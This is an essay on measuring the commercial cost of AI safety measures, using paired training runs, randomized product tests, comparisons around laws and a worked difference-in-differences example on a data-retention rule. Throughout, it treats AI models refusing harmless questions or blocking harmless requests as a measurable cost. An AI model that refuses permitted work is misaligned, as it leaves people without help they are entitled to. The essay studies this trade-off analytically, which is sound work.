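In a paired training run, a developer trains two copies of a model identically except for the safety step. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) reports such a run with an open model of 8 billion parameters. Both copies learned from the same 60,000 examples of ordinary instructions. One copy then learned from 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other from 20,000 safety examples.

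An automated judge compared the two copies' answers to harmless questions that look dangerous. In English, it rated the answer from the copy without safety training more helpful 57.9% of the time. The other 42.1% includes any ties. In the main experiment, native speakers chose the same winner as this judge in 88% to 93% of cases where neither called a tie.

Giving both copies the same amount of training improves on many earlier experiments. But the ordinary examples that one copy gets in place of safety examples also teach it to be helpful, so part of the measured difference between the copies may come from those examples rather than from the safety training. A third copy trained on neither set would separate the two effects.

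The figure averaged only 41.6% in four other languages. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the safety examples were all in English and probably had little effect on answers in those languages. Researchers should therefore always report the safety gained together with the cost.

Measuring that gain is difficult too. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on tasks with one-word or one-letter answers. Some of the models then answered dangerous questions in the same way, and an automated judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The conclusions also changed with the choice of safety test and judge, so a good study would use several of each and have people check a sample of the labels.

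The measured loss also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt is 50% before and after training. With ten attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would still solve only one. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared 14 pairs of models from before and after general training of this kind and found that the loss started near zero and grew with the number of attempts for almost every pair. Single-attempt scores could therefore miss a loss that matters to customers who run a model many times and keep the best result.

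The cost may also depend on when in training the safety step comes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding alignment data during pre-training only marginally affected general capabilities. Testing this on a leading model would mean paying for pre-training twice. Yoon and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to fully retrain even the open models they studied, and outsiders can't retrain closed models.

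Even a perfect pair of models wouldn't show how much money a developer loses. Caoui (2025) offers a partial solution, using randomized comparisons of chatbot answers to estimate consumer demand. In that draft, the estimated benefit to consumers from AI models rose by $37 to $53 per user per month between 2024 and 2025. Applying the method to paired runs could put a dollar value on the helpfulness lost in safety training. But people's tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone and length, so researchers would have to check that safety training hadn't simply made the answers longer or more formal.

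### Randomized product tests

Software companies routinely test changes on a random sample of their customers. An AI developer could likewise randomly assign customers to a strict safeguard or a looser one, then track each group's use, spending and cancellations for several months. With enough customers, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way. The developer should assign whole organizations to a group, because colleagues share accounts and would notice if only some of them got refusals.

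Counting only cancellations would understate the loss, because a customer annoyed by refusals can send half its requests to a rival without canceling. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined four popular apps that let people use AI models and found that each app's users relied on a mix of models.

Most customers will never trigger the safeguard, so the average effect may look tiny. If the strict version lowers average spending by 0.3% and only 3% of customers ever trigger it, those customers have cut their spending by 10% (0.3 ÷ 3), assuming they normally spend as much as everyone else and the others don't change their behavior. A developer would need about 58,000 customers in each group to reliably detect a fall in retention from 90% to 89.5%.

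A developer can measure the effect of false alarms without switching off its protection against biological weapons for a random half of its customers, which would be too risky. It can compare two safeguards that stop dangerous requests equally well but differ in how often they raise false alarms. It can also vary what happens after a false alarm, for example by giving some customers an explanation and others an answer from a weaker model.

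Another ethical option is to randomize the order in which customers receive a new safeguard. Anthropic planned to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its replacement for the 30-day retention rule, in phases from the fall of 2026. If the company randomized the order, it could compare customers who had moved to the new system with those who still had zero retention, and find out whether the monitoring itself reduces spending.

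The main threat to a product test is contact between the groups, for instance when customers with the strict version hear that others get fewer refusals. The test doesn't measure effects on reputation, since both groups read the same news about the developer, or effects on people who never became customers. It also doesn't show how rivals would respond if the developer gave everyone the strict version.

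### Comparing developers before and after a law

Researchers could estimate the cost by comparing developers that a new safety law covers with those it exempts. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on large developers. Researchers could track how release dates, prices, staffing and usage changed in both groups after each law took effect.

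The companies above the threshold are also the fastest-growing and best-funded, so their results might have changed differently from those of companies below it even without the California law. They also knew about the law months before it took effect in January 2026 and could prepare early, so a study that counted those months as "before" would miss some of the cost.

There are also very few developers to compare. If a law covers five of eight, researchers can calculate the loss for each of the 56 possible groups of five. The effect would meet the usual 5% standard for significance only if the five developers the law actually covers had the largest or second-largest loss.

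The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a worse natural experiment, because developers chose whether to sign it. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the AI Act, so comparing them with developers that signed the whole code would at best show the cost of following the code instead of complying with the Act in some other way.

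Researchers would do better to measure how many days later a developer's models reach Europe than the United States, and compare that delay before and after the AI Act's duties began in August 2025. Europe's privacy and competition laws can also delay a release, so researchers would need the company's stated reason for each delay.

Studying a law that covers all the largest developers can show how far they fall behind smaller or foreign rivals, but not how far one of them would fall behind by acting alone. The largest developers already did much of what SB 53 requires, so an estimated effect near zero might only mean that the law changed little.

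### Following usage week by week

Outsiders can already see how much people use individual models through marketplaces such as OpenRouter. Fradkin used its daily figures for 249 models to follow demand around three releases in early 2025. The same method could follow demand around the date when a developer tightens or loosens a safeguard. A simple version would estimate

**log(use) = model + week + *a* × safeguard + *b* × log(price) + *c* × capability**

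The "model" term accounts for anything about a model that stays the same, such as its brand, and the "week" term accounts for growth of the whole market. If *a* is −0.05, the safeguard reduces use by about 5%.

The price term needs care because expensive models tend to be better. This also complicated the price comparison in OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI*. Fradkin points out that learning how demand responds to price would require changes in the price of the same model.

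Researchers who control for capability should use the model's score without its safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards lowered its score on a science exam by almost 38 points. If researchers controlled for the lower score, they would attribute customers' dissatisfaction to weak capability and conclude that the safeguards had done no competitive harm.

The main threat is that something else changes at the same time as the safeguard. Developers often revise safeguards when they release a new model. Anthropic, for example, relaxed its retention rule when it launched Fable 5.1, according to The Stack. Quality can also drift while the model's name stays the same, especially for open models that many companies host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists this risk for anyone choosing between hosts.

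OpenRouter's customers mostly use AI for programming and role-playing, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT's own app. Usage that one model loses may also go to another model from the same developer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell while rivals' models showed no obvious change. If a safeguard on one Claude model leads people to switch to another Claude model, Anthropic may lose very little.

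### A worked example

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable is a good candidate for this method because it changed the terms only for customers with zero-retention agreements. The invented figures below show the average customer's monthly spending on all Claude models.

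| | May, before the rule | July, after it | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with zero-retention agreements | $100,000 | $116,000 | 16% |
| Other business customers | $40,000 | $50,000 | 25% |

A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the rule did no harm, since the affected customers spent 16% more. But other customers' spending grew by 25%. If the affected customers had kept pace, they would have spent $125,000 in July, so the rule seems to have cost Anthropic $9,000 a month for each of them, or 7.2%. The formula is

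**effect = (affected after ÷ affected before) ÷ (unaffected after ÷ unaffected before) − 1**

which gives 1.16 ÷ 1.25 − 1 = −7.2%. Economists usually take logarithms, which turn the divisions into subtractions and explain the method's name.

The result depends on assuming that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If they would instead have grown by the same dollar amount, subtracting $10,000 from $16,000 would show that the rule had *raised* spending by $6,000. The percentage version makes more sense here because the affected customers are so much larger, but an analyst who saw both results before choosing a method could pick the more convenient one.

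Researchers can partly check the assumption by looking at earlier months. If the affected customers' spending was already growing more slowly in March and April, the rule can't explain the whole gap. Because Fable and the rule arrived on the same day, the calculation also assumes that both groups would have been equally keen on Fable without the rule. That is harder to check, and the best evidence would be how each group's spending changed after earlier Claude releases.

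### How a rival's launch would spoil the estimate

Fradkin's analysis of model releases assumes that no other event of similar importance affected demand at the same time. Difference-in-differences allows for such an event if it changes both groups' spending by the same percentage. Suppose a rival launches a strong model in July and takes 8% of spending from each group. The affected customers would then spend $106,720 and the others $46,000, but the estimate would still be −7.2%.

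The effect of the rival's new model doesn't cancel out if the model particularly suits banks and hospitals, which are more likely to have zero-retention agreements. If the rival takes 8% from the affected group and only 2% from the other, the estimate becomes (1.0672 ÷ 1.225) − 1, or −12.9%. Almost half of that loss is due to the rival's model.

Banks and hospitals without zero-retention agreements could help correct this, since the launch affects them but the rule doesn't. If their spending fell by 6.1% relative to other customers not affected by the rule, dividing 0.871 by 0.939 would bring the estimate back to about −7.2%. The correction works only if banks and hospitals with and without the agreements were equally interested in the rival's model.

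Researchers shouldn't exclude every loss to a rival, though. If customers leave because a competitor still offers zero retention, that loss is part of the rule's competitive cost. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic warned in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer if other developers had no such requirement.

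The cleanest period for a study is the seven weeks from July 1, when Fable came back online, to August 19, when OpenAI previewed its alternative (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). That is probably too short to capture large companies' decisions.

### Adding the estimates together

Several of these designs can measure the same lost revenue. Suppose a developer makes two versions of a model in paired runs, one with stricter refusals, and offers each version to a random group of customers. If customers spend less on the stricter version, that drop already includes their reaction to its weaker answers, so adding a dollar value from the paired runs would count the loss twice.

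The cost of computing power can also be counted twice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool". In Gan's model, chips for safety research come either from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer. An analyst can count either the revenue the chips would have earned or the delay to capability research, but not both.

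The table adds up the yearly cost for an invented developer, in millions of dollars. The standard error shows how uncertain each estimate is.

| Estimate | Amount | Standard error | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answers, from paired runs | 8 | 2 | 0, because the product test includes it |
| Lost spending, from the product test | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Extra staff and outside testers | 20 | 1 | 20 |
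| Rental value of chips used for safety | 12 | 1 | 0, because the delay includes it |
| Delay of the next model | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Profit from new customers who want safety | 15 | 10 | −15 |
| **Net cost** | | **about 23** | **45** |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(3² + 1² + 20² + 10²), or about $23 million. The 95% range runs from almost nothing to about $90 million. Delay accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance (400 of 510), so this developer would narrow the range far more by keeping better records of its delays than by running another test of refusals.

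The $45 million is only the developer's own loss. If its rivals earn an extra $25 million from the customers it lost, the gap between the developer and its rivals widens by $70 million. Fradkin's work on which models replace each other is a first step towards measuring those gains.

### The first unit of safety and the last

Testing a safety measure at only two settings gives the average cost over the range between them. To find out whether each further increase in strictness costs more than the last, a developer has to test at least three settings, such as a filter adjusted to wrongly block 1, 5 and 20 requests in 10,000.

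Gan's model illustrates how quickly the cost might rise. In its starting allocation, customers use 45% of computing power. The baseline assumes that the value of their services is proportional to the square root of the computing power they use, so each equal cut lowers that value by more than the one before. Moving the first 5 percentage points of computing power from customers to safety lowers the value by 5.7%. When customers have only 10% left, moving another 5 points lowers it by 13.8% of the original value.

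The cheapest source of computing power for safety can also change. Suppose customers can use all the computing power that capability research releases once the most powerful systems are finished. In Gan's baseline, the next unit of computing power for safety should come from customers when they are giving up about a tenth of their services during the race. When they are giving up about a third, slowing capability research is cheaper. An estimate based on a small safety measure that reduced customers' services could therefore be badly wrong for a large one that delays the next model.

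### Why a long pause may be different

The cost of a long delay can't be estimated by multiplying the cost of a short one. At Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate of about 13% a month, a one-month delay could leave revenue about 12% lower. Multiplying that by 12 would imply that a one-year pause costs more than 100% of revenue, which is impossible. If the pause shifts growth back by a year, revenue ends up 77% lower (1 − 1/1.13¹²).

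Even 77% could be far too low or too high. Customers may tolerate a model that is slightly behind. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular on OpenRouter than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini was cheaper and scored 72.9% on a coding test to Claude's 60.4%. Limits on Gemini's free version explain some of this, but Fradkin suggests that brand or links with particular coding tools may also keep users loyal. That loyalty might not survive a year without a new model, and employees and investors could leave too. But a long pause would probably require an agreement or a law that also stopped rivals, in which case the developer might not fall behind at all.

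Developers probably delay a release when they have little to lose by waiting, so the three weeks when a government order took Fable offline could be more informative than a voluntary delay. Anthropic's records would show how many customers came back and how quickly. But the order came three days after the launch, before many companies depended on the model.

### What developers would have to disclose

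| What researchers need | What developers publish now |
|---|---|
| Planned and actual release dates, with the reason for each gap | Occasional announcements, such as Anthropic's six-week delay |
| Share of staff and computing power used for safety | No regular figures |
| Harmless requests blocked in real use, by industry | Scattered averages, such as "fewer than 5%" of Fable 5 sessions |
| A dated record of every change to a safeguard | News of the larger changes |
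| Spending and cancellations among affected customers | No regular figures |

According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and detailed documentation for each new model family. These documents cover how dangerous the models are and how the company protects against misuse, but they aren't meant to show what that protection costs the company.

Company accounts give only a rough idea of what safety measures cost. Gan calculates that at least 73% of one leading developer's spending on computing power was not for serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety research with capability research. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus that covers risks to the public. Such a prospectus could sensibly include figures on safety spending and delays too.

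More data won't help much if developers publish only the results they like. They could reduce this problem by registering each study in advance, which means publishing a plan that specifies the safeguard, the groups, the dates and the calculation before anyone sees the results. In the retention example, they would state in the plan whether the analyst will compare percentages or dollars. Readers could also use a public list of plans to see when a developer had run ten tests but reported only two of them.

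Outside analysts should run the main calculation and have a contractual right to publish the result, whatever it is. They could work on the developer's computers, so customers' records would not leave the company. The developer should pay them a fixed fee through a third party, since an analyst who depends on the next contract has a reason to favor the developer. Storing the code would also help, so that nobody has to guess how the original researchers matched their groups, as Andrew King had to.

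### Secrecy and gaming

Developers can reasonably object that publishing these figures would help attackers and competitors. An attacker might learn from a detailed record of safeguard changes which filter had just become weaker, and a rival could benefit from knowing a planned release date. Most of this information quickly becomes less useful, so developers could publish it after six or twelve months. Analysts can also report a safeguard's effect on spending without revealing how the safeguard works.

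Each company's data is harder to keep secret when only a few companies take part. If two developers contribute to a combined total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Sharing data on prices and customers could also break competition law. A statistical agency or university would have to collect the data and publish results only when enough companies had contributed, so it might never publish some of the most useful results.

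Gaming may be the more serious problem. If governments reward developers for devoting a high share of their computing power to safety, developers can relabel ordinary research as safety research. Gan notes that the two are hard to tell apart and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. Outside reviewers could inspect a random sample of projects, but they would still disagree about some of them.

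A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could test a clumsy safeguard and report a high cost, while one that wanted to reassure investors could test a filter that hardly blocks anything and report almost no cost. To prevent both, outsiders should help choose the safeguard and test how well it works with questions the developer hasn't seen. Developers with the most embarrassing results would still have the most reason to refuse to take part, so voluntary studies would probably miss them.
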